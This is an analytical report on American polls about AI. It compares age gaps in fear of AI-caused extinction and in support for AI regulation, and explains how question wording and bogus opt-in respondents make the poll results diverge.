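YouGov has gone on asking how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. By the spring of 2026 the share was 45%, practically the same as in 2023. The breakdown by age was completely different. These are the percentages YouGov found between March 31 and April 2, 2026:

| | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
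| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very concerned | 15 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Somewhat concerned | 28 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Not very concerned | 27 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| Not at all concerned | 8 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Not sure | 22 | 19 | 16 | 15 |

Adding the first two rows gives 43% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest who were concerned, an age gap of −1 point. With 282 respondents under 30 and 209 aged 65 and older, the margin of error for the gap is between 11 and 12 points. A true gap of 10 points in either direction would fit these figures, but one of 30 would not. Leaving out people who were unsure makes little difference, with about 55% of the youngest group and 52% of the oldest concerned.

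Although the national figure held steady, concern was 17 points lower among adults under 30 and 14 points higher among those 65 and older than in the second poll of 2023. The rise among older people is easy to believe, since AI was far more familiar by 2026 and warnings about it were far more common. The fall among the young is harder to explain, because Pew found that their general concern about AI rose 13 points over the same three years. Their worries may have shifted from extinction to jobs. The 2023 figure may also have been too high, partly because of insincere answers.

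The way the question was asked also changed. In 2026 it came at the end of a long series on AI that covered deepfakes, job losses and the use of deadly force, and people were asked it even if they thought extinction was impossible. These changes might have led older people who would have dismissed the idea in 2023 to answer "somewhat concerned". They can't be the whole explanation, because the first poll of 2023 also let everyone answer and still found older people less concerned.

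Adults under 30 in this sample were just as concerned about extinction overall as those 65 and older, though fewer were "not at all concerned" (8% against 17%), a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce. But they were less worried about AI in general. When YouGov let respondents choose from a list of feelings about AI advances, 39% of the youngest group chose "concerned", against 53% of the oldest.

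YouGov found that a gap opened between liberals and conservatives as the age gap narrowed. The parties were still close in the spring 2026 poll, with 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned about extinction.

### Why the shares run from 22% to 73%

Between about a fifth and three-quarters of Americans seem to fear that AI will destroy humanity, depending on the poll, mostly because the polls ask different questions. The lowest figure comes from a YouGov poll in May and June 2026, which asked whether people agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), everyone on Earth will die. The highest comes from Quinnipiac, which asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. Another poll, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), asked about degrees of risk.

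| Date | What people affirmed | Share (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2026 | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | 22 | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 | Jain |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41 | YouGov |
| June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43 | YouGov |
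| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45 | YouGov |
| September 2026 | There is a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | about 67 | The Express Tribune |
| September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73 | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The same person could give a worried answer to some of these questions and a calm answer to others without contradicting herself. Someone who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 5% would probably say she is concerned, since most people would not board a plane that had a 5% chance of crashing. She would certainly agree that AI could threaten human survival, but she would not call extinction likely, and she would reject the statement that everyone will die.

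The superintelligence statement, which YouGov adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky without naming him to respondents, is the most extreme of these claims because it allows for no other outcome. Half of Americans disagreed with it, and 28% neither agreed nor disagreed. The statement is also conditional, so someone who thinks nobody will ever build a superintelligence can agree with it without worrying. People can also disagree with it and still fear that terrorists will use a much simpler AI to make a virus. The 22% who agreed therefore doesn't measure how many people expect to die because of AI.

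Results also vary because some polls make it easier to answer "don't know". In YouGov's spring poll, 18% were unsure whether AI ending humanity concerned them, while only about 2% gave no answer in Quinnipiac's. Among those who did answer, about 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. The weaker wording probably explains much of the remaining gap. The news may explain some of it, since Quinnipiac polled after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents.

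People may also have different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting alone, so many of the 73% were probably thinking of misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but an AI could harm many people without coming close to ending humanity.

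Comparing polls with different wordings can create false trends too. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and in 2026 Jain found that 27% of registered voters thought it likely. This gap doesn't show that belief in extinction fell by 17 points, because the polls also differed in other ways. The later one excluded adults who aren't registered to vote, and YouGov had asked about AI as one of nine threats, several of which people rated as more likely.

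The age gap, like the totals, may depend on which question is asked. Answers about concern can reflect temperament, while answers about likelihood are closer to what people believe. Answers about superintelligence depend on what people think AI can do. In the same YouGov poll, 48% of adults under 45 said AI was already about as good as humans or better at thinking and reasoning, compared with 31% of those 45 and older. That could make superintelligence easier for younger adults to imagine. But 45% of younger adults also expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 31% of older adults, which might make them less inclined to think it would kill them.

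### What probability-based surveys add

No probability-based survey is known to have confirmed the 2023 gap, so there is no probability-based estimate of its size. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, people under 30 express "higher levels of concern" than people 60 or older. That remark directly follows a comparison of how many Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing "too fast", so in context it means that more young people than old people chose "too fast" over "about right" and "too slow". People can find AI too fast because it threatens their jobs, or because their school or employer can't keep up with it, without fearing that it could end humanity.

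In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This concern is closer to the fear of catastrophe, but people can want AI kept under control without believing it could kill everyone.

Young adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys were more pessimistic about AI's impact on the country, but this doesn't show that they are more likely to fear extinction, because people who expect mass unemployment would also predict a negative impact.

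Quinnipiac's September question comes closest to testing whether young people also stand out in a probability-based survey, but the 73% covers adults of all ages and would need to be broken down by generation. A breakdown of the 38% who were "very concerned" would be more useful. Almost anyone can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, so the 73% might vary little by age even if one generation were far more frightened than another.

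## Do younger or older people want more regulation of AI?

Young and old Americans are about equally likely to think that government does too little to regulate AI. Older people are more likely to call regulation urgent and to put protecting the public ahead of innovation. On some specific issues, such as data centres and political advertising, younger people favour tighter restrictions than older people do. It is less clear which group is keener to halt the development of more powerful AI, because the most detailed figures come from an advocacy group's online poll.

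### Is government doing enough?

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found a 23-point gap between Generation Z and the Silent Generation on whether government is doing enough to regulate AI, which came from the many older people who gave no opinion. These are the full results, in percentages:

| | Generation Z | Millennials | Generation X | Baby boomers | Silent Generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
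| Not doing enough | 78 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 55 |
| Doing enough | 13 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| No opinion | 8 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 36 |
| Not doing enough, among those with an opinion | 86 | 82 | 85 | 87 | 86 |

The last row is the first row divided by the sum of the first two rows. This gives 78 ÷ (78 + 13), or 86%, for Generation Z and 55 ÷ (55 + 9), or 86%, for the Silent Generation.

This calculation assumes that people without an opinion would split the way the rest of their generation did. The gap would stay at 23 points if everyone without an opinion, in both generations, said when pressed that government is doing enough. It would be 9 points if they split evenly, and −5 if they all wanted more from government. Many of them may have no view at all, since half of the Silent Generation said they knew hardly anything about AI.

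Excluding people with no opinion narrows the gap between the parties but doesn't remove it. Among all respondents, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said government was not doing enough. Among those with an opinion, the shares were 94% and 72%.

Quinnipiac also asked whether businesses are doing enough to be open about how they use AI. Among all respondents, 77% of Generation Z and 64% of the Silent Generation said they were not. Counting only those with an opinion reverses the gap, with 82% of Generation Z and 89% of the Silent Generation saying so.

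The Annenberg Public Policy Center avoids most of this difficulty, because no more than 3% of any age group in its surveys was unsure whether government has regulated AI enough. These are the percentages who thought government had done too little or too much:

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too little, February–March 2026 | 70 | 57 | 65 | 73 |
| Too little, June–July 2026 | 74 | 64 | 67 | 70 |
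| Too much, February–March 2026 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Too much, June–July 2026 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 6 |

In both waves, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was within the margin of error, and people aged 30–49 were the least likely to say "too little." In the winter they were 13 points below the youngest group and 16 points below the oldest, which is more than chance would usually produce. By the summer these gaps had shrunk to 10 and 6 points.

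People aged 30–49 also use AI the most, and in the summer 63% of Annenberg's heavy users said "too little", compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Heavy users made up 46% of the 30–49 group and 21% of the oldest group. Multiplying that 25-point difference by the 8-point difference in opinion suggests that AI use can explain only about 2 points of the gap between the two age groups.

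Few people of any age thought government had regulated too much, but this view was about twice as common among people under 50 as among those over 50.

Age also made little difference when the question was even more general. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* describes a Vanderbilt University survey of 1,032 adults in February 2026, in which 56% of people aged 18–29 and 58% of those 65 and older favoured regulation. Republicans were slightly more in favour than Democrats (61% against 56%), whereas in Annenberg's surveys the share saying "too little" was more than 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Annenberg asks people to judge what government has done, and Democrats in 2026 may have faulted a Republican administration regardless of their views on AI. The party gap therefore depends heavily on the wording, but the age gap was close to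 zero with both wordings.

### A seven-country study that found a difference

A much larger survey found that support for regulation rises with age. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Dynata, a survey company, drew the respondents from its online panels and set quotas for age, gender and education.

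Respondents rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28, with a standard deviation of 1.63. Lundgren and Tallberg used a regression to estimate how the rating varied with age among people with the same gender, education, income, occupation, political ideology, knowledge of AI, trust in government, trust in technology firms and view of AI as a risk or an opportunity. They also allowed the average rating to differ by country.

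Compared with otherwise similar people aged 18–34, older people gave these ratings:

| Age group | Difference in rating (points on the 7-point scale) |
| --- | --- |
| 35–49 | +0.18 |
| 50–64 | +0.45 |
| 65+ | +0.60 |

The estimate for the oldest group has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.76, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is more than a third of a standard deviation and nearly as large as the difference between people who saw AI as a risk and those who saw it as an opportunity (0.63).

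Older people were more likely to agree at all, so their greater readiness to say "strongly agree" where younger people said "agree" can't fully explain the age difference. In a second model that separated only ratings of 5 or more (any level of agreement) from lower ratings, the odds of agreeing were about 2.3 times as high at 65 and older as at 18–34. If 65% of a group of young people agreed, odds 2.3 times as high would mean that about 81% of a similar group of older people agreed.

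The regression compares people who see the same amount of risk in AI, so these figures differ from the age gap as this report defines it. If young people in some country are more worried than their elders, their worry would raise their support for regulation and narrow the actual gap without changing the coefficient for age. Worry alone could hardly close the gap, since the most worried people were only 0.63 points more supportive than the least worried. Differences in education could narrow it further, because highly educated people were 0.66 points more supportive than people with little education, and young adults in many countries have had more schooling than their grandparents.

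The result therefore suggests that older people are more willing to support regulation than younger people who see the same level of danger. So even if young voters come to fear AI more than older voters do, their support for regulation might not exceed older voters' support by as much.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the study. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main analyses before the survey, but not this regression. The regression also estimates a single age effect across all seven countries, so it doesn't establish that the effect exists in the United States. And about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Random answers would average 4, well below the actual mean of 5.28, so if young people were more likely to answer carelessly, their support would look weaker than it is.

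The study also doesn't necessarily conflict with the American surveys. A person who mildly favours regulation and sees very little of it will answer "too little" in the Annenberg survey, as will a person who strongly favours it, whereas the seven-point scale distinguishes between them.

### Urgency and innovation

Older voters in the US see AI regulation as more urgent than younger voters do. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters from May 2026. Overall, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The share was 69% among voters under 30 and 84% among those 65 and older.

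The age gap was wider when the pollsters asked whether protecting the public interest or promoting innovation should come first. Among voters under 30, 66% chose protecting the public, compared with 88% of those 65 and older, a gap of −22 points. The difference between parties was much smaller, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing to protect the public.

Fox News draws its samples at random from a national voter file, so an unusual online panel can't be the cause. Chance is also unlikely to be the cause. If about 150 of the voters were under 30 and 250 were 65 or older, and weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Annenberg's survey, the margin of error for these gaps would be about 11 points. However, Fox News surveyed only registered voters, while Annenberg and Quinnipiac also included unregistered people, who are disproportionately young.

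Young people can agree with older people that government has done too little to regulate AI and still find the issue less urgent. Most people think government does too little about many things but consider only a few of them urgent. A poll that asks only whether people want more or less regulation won't measure this difference.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules for AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in an opt-in online poll in June (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). Respondents chose between a government that focuses on helping American companies develop AI quickly and one that reviews advanced AI for serious risks before release. Among people aged 18–34, 55% chose safety review, compared with 78% of those 65 and older. Among those who took a side, the shares were 66% and 90%, almost the same as in the Fox News poll, which used a different sample and different wording.

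But the direction of the age gap depends on what people would have to give up. In a Fox News poll five months before the survey on urgency, the same two polling firms asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were more likely to choose it than voters 65 and older.

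Young people probably didn't become less cautious between December and May, since Pew's series shows their concern rising over the longer period. The mention of China is a better explanation. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they cared more about keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies or about giving developers freedom to innovate. Keeping it from enemies mattered more to 87% of people 65 and older, compared with 54% of those aged 18–34. Older people may readily give up innovation for safety, yet be reluctant to give up an advantage over China. Young people are less concerned about rival countries, so they have less reason to think that developing AI quickly will protect them.

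In the December survey, voters 65 and older preferred Congress to oversee AI, while younger voters leaned towards letting the technology industry monitor itself. This preference for self-monitoring would help explain why young voters wanted AI to develop slowly but were less likely to call federal regulation urgent. It is hard to reconcile with their distrust of technology companies, unless they trust Congress even less.

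Age made little difference to whether voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In May, 49% of voters under 30 and 54% of those 65 and older favored coordination. Six in ten Democrats also did, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the country act alone.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Most Americans of every age think AI is advancing too quickly, but polls differ on whether older people are more likely to think so. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that between 61% and 65% of each age group held this view. In May, YouGov found that 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those 65 and older did. A third of the under-30s in the YouGov poll thought the pace was about right.

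The difference between the two polls may come mostly from people who are unsure. According to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of all adults in the February survey said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were unsure. In YouGov's poll, the three substantive answers add up to 100%, so nobody counted as unsure. Excluding the unsure from Pew's results raises the "too quickly" share to 75%, close to YouGov's 71%.

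Leaving out people without an opinion removed an age gap on Quinnipiac's question about regulation, but it could produce one on the question about AI's pace. In the same Pew survey, 8% of adults under 30 and 21% of those 65 and older were unsure how AI would affect society. If the same shares were unsure about its pace, and 63% of each group said "too quickly", then among people with an opinion the figures would be 68% (63 ÷ 92) for the youngest and 80% (63 ÷ 79) for the oldest. That gap of about −11 points would be about three-quarters the size of YouGov's −15.

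When YouGov asked about pace again at the end of May, fewer people chose a substantive answer. Majorities in every age group thought the pace was too quick, while 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of older adults thought it was about right (YouGov, 2026). Both YouGov polls found young people a little more comfortable with the speed of AI. The AP-NORC poll in October apparently found the opposite, with people under 30 more likely than people 60 or older to say "too fast". On balance, the evidence for an age gap on pace is weak.

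People who say AI is moving "too fast" do not necessarily want anyone to slow it down. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 54% of both Generation Z and baby boomers said AI was developing faster than they had expected, so younger people seem no better prepared for its speed than older people.

### Safety tests, bans and data centres

Polls about specific measures come closer to the choices that a legislature would face. The AI Policy Institute asked about more than a dozen of them in June. An advocacy body can choose its questions to produce the totals it wants, but it has less reason to favour one age group over another. These are the percentages who supported some of the measures:

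| Measure | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap (18–34 minus 65+) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 46 | 72 | 76 | 83 | −37 |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal office that tests AI | 41 | 61 | 65 | 78 | −37 |
| Protection for AI company employees who report dangers | 51 | 68 | 74 | 78 | −27 |
| Government review before release, required instead of voluntary | 50 | 62 | 67 | 74 | −24 |
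| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 74 | 83 | 87 | 94 | −20 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 44 | 56 | 52 | 61 | −17 |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | 76 | 75 | 83 | 91 | −15 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, instead of no regulation | 64 | 53 | 61 | 74 | −10 |
| Mandatory guardrails, instead of no regulation | 75 | 71 | 79 | 84 | −9 |
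| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, instead of guardrails | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 | +3 |

The poll's published margin of error implies a design effect of about 1.85. With that design effect, and with 215 respondents aged 18–34 and 306 aged 65 and older, the margin of error for the gap between the two groups is about 12 percentage points when support is near one half and about 9 when support is above three-quarters. Most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance, and all except the one in the last row are in the same direction.

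The age gaps in support remain when unsure respondents are excluded. On the bill requiring safety tests, 22% of the youngest group and 14% of the oldest were unsure. Among those who took a side, 59% of the youngest group and 95% of the oldest supported the bill. Nearly a third of the whole youngest group opposed it.

The youngest group's answers are hard to reconcile. When asked to choose between no regulation and rules requiring companies to adopt safety measures, 75% chose the rules, but only 46% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful AI for safety. Among people 65 and older, the shares were 84% and 83%. Support in the youngest group was therefore 9 points lower than in the oldest on the first question and 37 points lower on the second, even though the same people answered both and the policies were similar.

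Unlike the other question, the institute's question about the bill included arguments for and against it, including the objection that it would slow innovation and give government too much control. Young people may find that objection more persuasive, which would fit the Fox News survey, where they were less likely to prioritize safety over innovation. But the age gap was also large when respondents chose between short descriptions of voluntary and required review, with no arguments given. Careless answers from young panel members could be part of the explanation.

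These young respondents were also unusually unconcerned about AI. In the same poll, 41% of people aged 18–34 were somewhat or mostly concerned about it, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Pew's probability-based survey that month found a gap of only 4 points. The advocacy poll is therefore reasonable evidence that young voters don't favor safety reviews more than older voters do, but poor evidence of how large the difference between them is.

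Pollsters have asked Americans about halting AI development since 2023, when YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities both asked about a pause. The AI Policy Institute asked about a stricter version, which would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than existing systems until further research proved it would be safe.

Young people were about as likely as older people to favour a ban, the most drastic option. When the alternative was no regulation, majorities of every age group chose the ban, and the 10-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups could be due to chance. Support was lowest among people aged 35–49. Similarly, in the Annenberg survey, people aged 30–49 were the least likely to say that government had done too little. When the alternative was guardrails, only about a fifth of people in most age groups still chose the ban.

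Questions about things that people can see or picture often show the opposite gap. The largest age differences on policy in Annenberg's surveys were over data centres. In February and March, 58% of adults aged 18–29 opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 41% of those 65 and older. By June and July, opposition had risen to 70% in the younger group and 57% in the older group. Both gaps, of 17 and 13 percentage points, are unlikely to be due to chance.

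Older people were more opposed to data centres in a poll by the AI Policy Institute. It asked people to choose between keeping data centres out of their community and allowing them with guardrails on AI, and 43% of those 65 and older chose to keep them out, compared with 27% of those aged 18–34. The Annenberg survey deserves more weight because it used a probability-based sample. It also asked about data centres without tying them to rules for AI.

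Young people were also the most restrictive about political advertising. In March, 43% of Generation Z told Quinnipiac that the federal government should ban all AI-generated images and audio in political ads, compared with 36% of baby boomers and 22% of the Silent Generation. The oldest people were again the most likely to have no opinion, but even among those who had one, 44% of Generation Z wanted a ban, compared with 28% of the Silent Generation.

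Baby boomers and Generation Z both overwhelmingly wanted some restriction on campaigns' use of AI. They differed mainly over how strict it should be, with baby boomers preferring a milder rule. Half of baby boomers wanted campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and 86% wanted either disclosure or a ban, close to Generation Z's 90%.

These polls suggest that young Americans want AI regulated about as much as older ones do, but for more immediate reasons, and that they are less willing to give up innovation for it. Younger and older people tend to give similar answers when asked whether current rules go far enough. Older people look more cautious when asked how urgent regulation is or how to weigh safety against innovation, while younger people look more cautious when asked to judge a data centre, a political advertisement or a weapon.

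Support for proposals to hold back AI that is smarter or more powerful than today's is the closest measure of caution about long-term risks. In the advocacy poll, older people were somewhat more supportive of these proposals, though a majority of the youngest group also backed them except when the question offered guardrails as an alternative. None of the questions gave a time frame for the harm, so a respondent who feared a cyberattack next year could have given the same answer as one who feared a catastrophe in 2060.

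## Why do polls disagree about the age gap?

Polls disagree about the age gap mainly because their results for young people differ. When pollsters ask an opt-in panel and a random sample nearly the same question, the older respondents in each give similar answers, but the younger ones often don't. Some of the "young" people in opt-in panels are bogus respondents who lie about their age, but they probably can't account for the whole difference. Polls that use random samples also get conflicting results, for reasons such as question wording.

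### The same question, two kinds of sample

The clearest conflict is over data centres. Between May 29 and June 1, 2026, YouGov asked its opt-in panel about building a new data centre in their community. Between mid-June and mid-July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its probability-based panel about building new ones in their area. These are the percentages:

| Sample and age | Support | Oppose | Neither or not sure | Support, among those who took a side |
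| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in, under 30 | 32 | 50 | 18 | 39 |
| Opt-in, 30+ | 22 | 62 | 16 | 26 |
| Random, 18–29 | 8 | 70 | 22 | 10 |
| Random, 30–49 | 14 | 60 | 25 | 19 |
| Random, 50–64 | 17 | 58 | 25 | 23 |
| Random, 65+ | 17 | 57 | 26 | 23 |

Among people aged 30 and over who took a side, support for data centres differs by only a few points between the two polls. Among those under 30, YouGov found four times as much support as Annenberg. The age gap also reverses, with young adults the most supportive group in YouGov's poll and the least supportive in Annenberg's.

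Timing can't explain the 24-point difference between the two polls. Annenberg asked the question both before and after YouGov found 32% in favour, and support in its youngest group was 10% in February and March and 8% in the later poll. Chance can't explain the difference either. If YouGov interviewed about 300 people under 30, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points.

Annenberg let people answer "neither", while YouGov let them answer "not sure". Even if all 22% of Annenberg's young adults who chose "neither" had supported data centres instead, opposition would have stayed at 70%, far above YouGov's 50%, although support would have risen to 30%, close to YouGov's figure.

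The polls may also disagree because people had AI in mind in one and not in the other. The definition of data centres that The Economist/YouGov (2026) gave respondents mentioned servers but not AI, though several questions about AI came just before it. The omission probably made little difference. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes an experiment on voters in which 35% supported building data centres nationally when the question mentioned AI and 37% when it didn't.

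A June survey of voters by the campaign group Climate Power (2026) gives YouGov's result some support. Young men were among the groups most favourable to data centres, with a net favourability of +15 points, compared with −5 among seniors. However, the question was about data centres in general, which voters like better than data centres near their homes, and the figures don't show what young women thought.

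The second conflict is over how younger adults expect AI to affect them personally. In the same YouGov poll, adults under 45 were more likely to expect a positive effect than a negative one. In February, Gottfried and colleagues had found the reverse among young adults surveyed by Pew.

| Sample and age | Positive | Negative | Positive, among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in, under 45 | 45 | 32 | 58 |
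| Opt-in, 45+ | 31 | 38 | 45 |
| Random, 18–29 | 20 | 37 | 35 |
| Random, 30–49 | 26 | 30 | 46 |
| Random, 50–64 | 24 | 28 | 46 |
| Random, 65+ | 17 | 28 | 38 |

Again, the Pew and YouGov results roughly match for older groups but not for younger ones. This comparison is weaker, though, because the questions were less alike. Pew asked about the next 20 years, while YouGov set no time limit. Pew also offered the answer "equally positive and negative", which about three in ten young adults chose, and YouGov had no such option.

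The missing "equally" option could matter a good deal. Averaging Pew's two younger groups in proportion to their size gives about 24% positive, 33% negative and 28% "equally". To match YouGov's 45% positive and 32% negative, about three-quarters of those who answered "equally" would have to lean positive when pressed, and none could lean negative. It is hard to believe that they lean so heavily one way, though they may well be hopeful about their own lives, especially since the older groups would have to split about evenly.

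### Respondents who pretend to be young

Opt-in panels pay so little per survey that people have to take many to make money. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, YouGov paid 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and gave a $15 gift card for 25,000 points, which comes to 30 to 60 cents a survey. Someone who takes surveys for the money gains nothing by reading the questions carefully.

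Bogus respondents may gain by lying about their age. Researchers have trouble finding young and Hispanic respondents, so someone who claims to be both is less likely to be turned away at the start of a survey. Pew's methodologists think this may be one reason bogus respondents so often say they are young. Some false claims to be Hispanic may just be careless, since surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question and bogus respondents tend to say yes.

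Pew identified people who give false answers by asking about things that are almost never true. In February 2022, 12% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero (Pew Research Center, 2024). In 2023, Pew asked several panels 16 yes/no questions on matters such as high blood pressure and workers' compensation. Many of these were uncommon, so hardly anyone could truthfully say yes to ten. Yet 15% of opt-in respondents who claimed to be 18–29 did so, compared with 8% of all opt-in respondents and 1% to 2% of people in probability-based panels.

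This tendency to agree with whatever a question states had already produced a misleading result about young Americans. In December 2023, a YouGov poll for The Economist reported that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The next month, Pew asked 5,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel the same question, word for word. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group, which showed that the entire age gap in the earlier poll had come from its sample.

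The same two polls also differed by 25 points on abortion. YouGov found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, while Pew found that 23% did. An error of that size can reverse a real age gap. In an earlier Pew survey, 26% of adults under 30 and 39% of older adults wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most cases. Adding 25 points to the younger group's figure would make young adults look more conservative than older ones.

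### Three ways to catch them

The problem would disappear if pollsters could reliably remove bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compares three methods for doing so, using 11,114 opt-in respondents whom Pew surveyed in November 2024. They came from Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents, not from YouGov's panel.

The simplest method was to ask trap questions. Pew asked whether respondents used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist (6% said yes), whether they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920 (9%), whether they had served on a rare type of icebreaker (8%) and whether they had visited the International Space Station (10%). Overall, 18% of the sample said yes to at least one of these questions.

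The next method was a commercial screening system, which asks a few questions before the survey and checks the respondent's device and location. Nearly half of the sample failed at least one of its checks, most often because of a poor written answer. The last method was to ask people for their name and address and keep only those who appeared in a national file of registered voters, which removed 64% of the sample.

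Mercer couldn't directly identify bogus respondents, so he measured the signs of bogus answering that remained after each method. One was the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions. Another was how much more often people chose an answer when it was at the top of a list instead of the bottom, since position shouldn't matter to people who read the whole list.

| | No screening | Traps | Commercial screening | Voter-file match |
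| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten or more yeses, all adults (%) | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Ten or more yeses, 18–29 (%) | 10 | 2 or less | 4 | 25 |
| Gain from top of list, all adults (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Gain from top of list, 18–29 (points) | 11 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Gain from top of list, 65+ (points) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Trap questions did best, but the first measure overstates how well they work. They were yes/no questions, so removing people who said yes to them was bound to remove people who tend to say yes to any question. List order is a fairer test, and trap questions and commercial screening removed roughly half or more of the list-order effect among young people.

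Matching to the voter file made things worse, because honest people were the ones most reluctant to hand over their address. Only 3% of those who refused were yea-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also supplied details good enough to match a real voter, possibly somebody else. (Fox News avoids this problem because its pollsters choose the names from the file themselves, so an impostor can't volunteer.)

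The two unscreened figures in the first column, for people aged 18–29 and 65 and older, imply that the order of the answer options alone can change an age gap by 8 points. Young people will look more concerned relative to older people if "very concerned" is listed first than if it is listed last.

Mercer suggests that many bogus respondents name the winner when asked how they voted, rather than simply saying yes or picking the first answer. In Pew's 2024 sample, people who answered yes ten or more times said they had voted for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points, whichever name came first. In an earlier study that asked about the 2020 election, such people favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Bogus answers were enough to put Trump 2 points ahead among voters in the 2024 sample who claimed to be 18–29. Removing those who fell into traps put Harris 3 points ahead.

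Insincere answers can push young people's apparent views in different directions on different questions. They would raise the share of young people who answer "concerned" when a poll asks about extinction, and the share who answer "positive" or "support" when it asks about personal benefits or data centres. This may partly explain why YouGov's young adults looked unusually frightened in 2023 and unusually hopeful in 2026.

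### YouGov's defence

Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, accepted that the Holocaust result was wrong. He told Undark that the survey team had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that it should have excluded about half of that group. YouGov has since tightened its rules. Rivers also argued that random polls are less random than they sound. A good response rate is now about 2%, and he doesn't think a little randomness at the start makes the people who answer a random sample.

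Others think critics drew too broad a lesson from the case. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, points out that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election and that YouGov's samples are better than those of most opt-in companies. But elections are an easy test for polls, because the question is familiar and accuracy is judged on the total for all voters, where errors among the young have little effect. Sides also advises caution when a finding depends on a small group such as young people.

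YouGov's main protection is that it recruits and keeps its own panel, which lets it compare a person's answers over years. *Reality Report* (Shakespeare, 2026), an account of these methods by YouGov's co-founder, describes checks on each new member's email address, device and location. People whose accounts look like duplicates or seem to be abroad must show a government identity document. During surveys, YouGov looks for people who rush, contradict their earlier answers or paste in text, and combines hundreds of such signs into a quality score.

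In the Economist/YouGov poll on data centres, 1,828 people finished the survey. About 9% of them were removed: 27 for taking less than five minutes, 10 for failing attention checks and 129 for other data-quality problems. In November 2025, YouGov tested itself and other panel companies for fraud, and put its own rate at 0.6% and the industry average at up to 16%. Even if every fraudulent YouGov panellist in that test had claimed to be under 30, and under-30s were a fifth of the panel, only 3% of that age group would have been fraudulent. However, the test was not independent, and the fraud rate doesn't include real people who answer carelessly.

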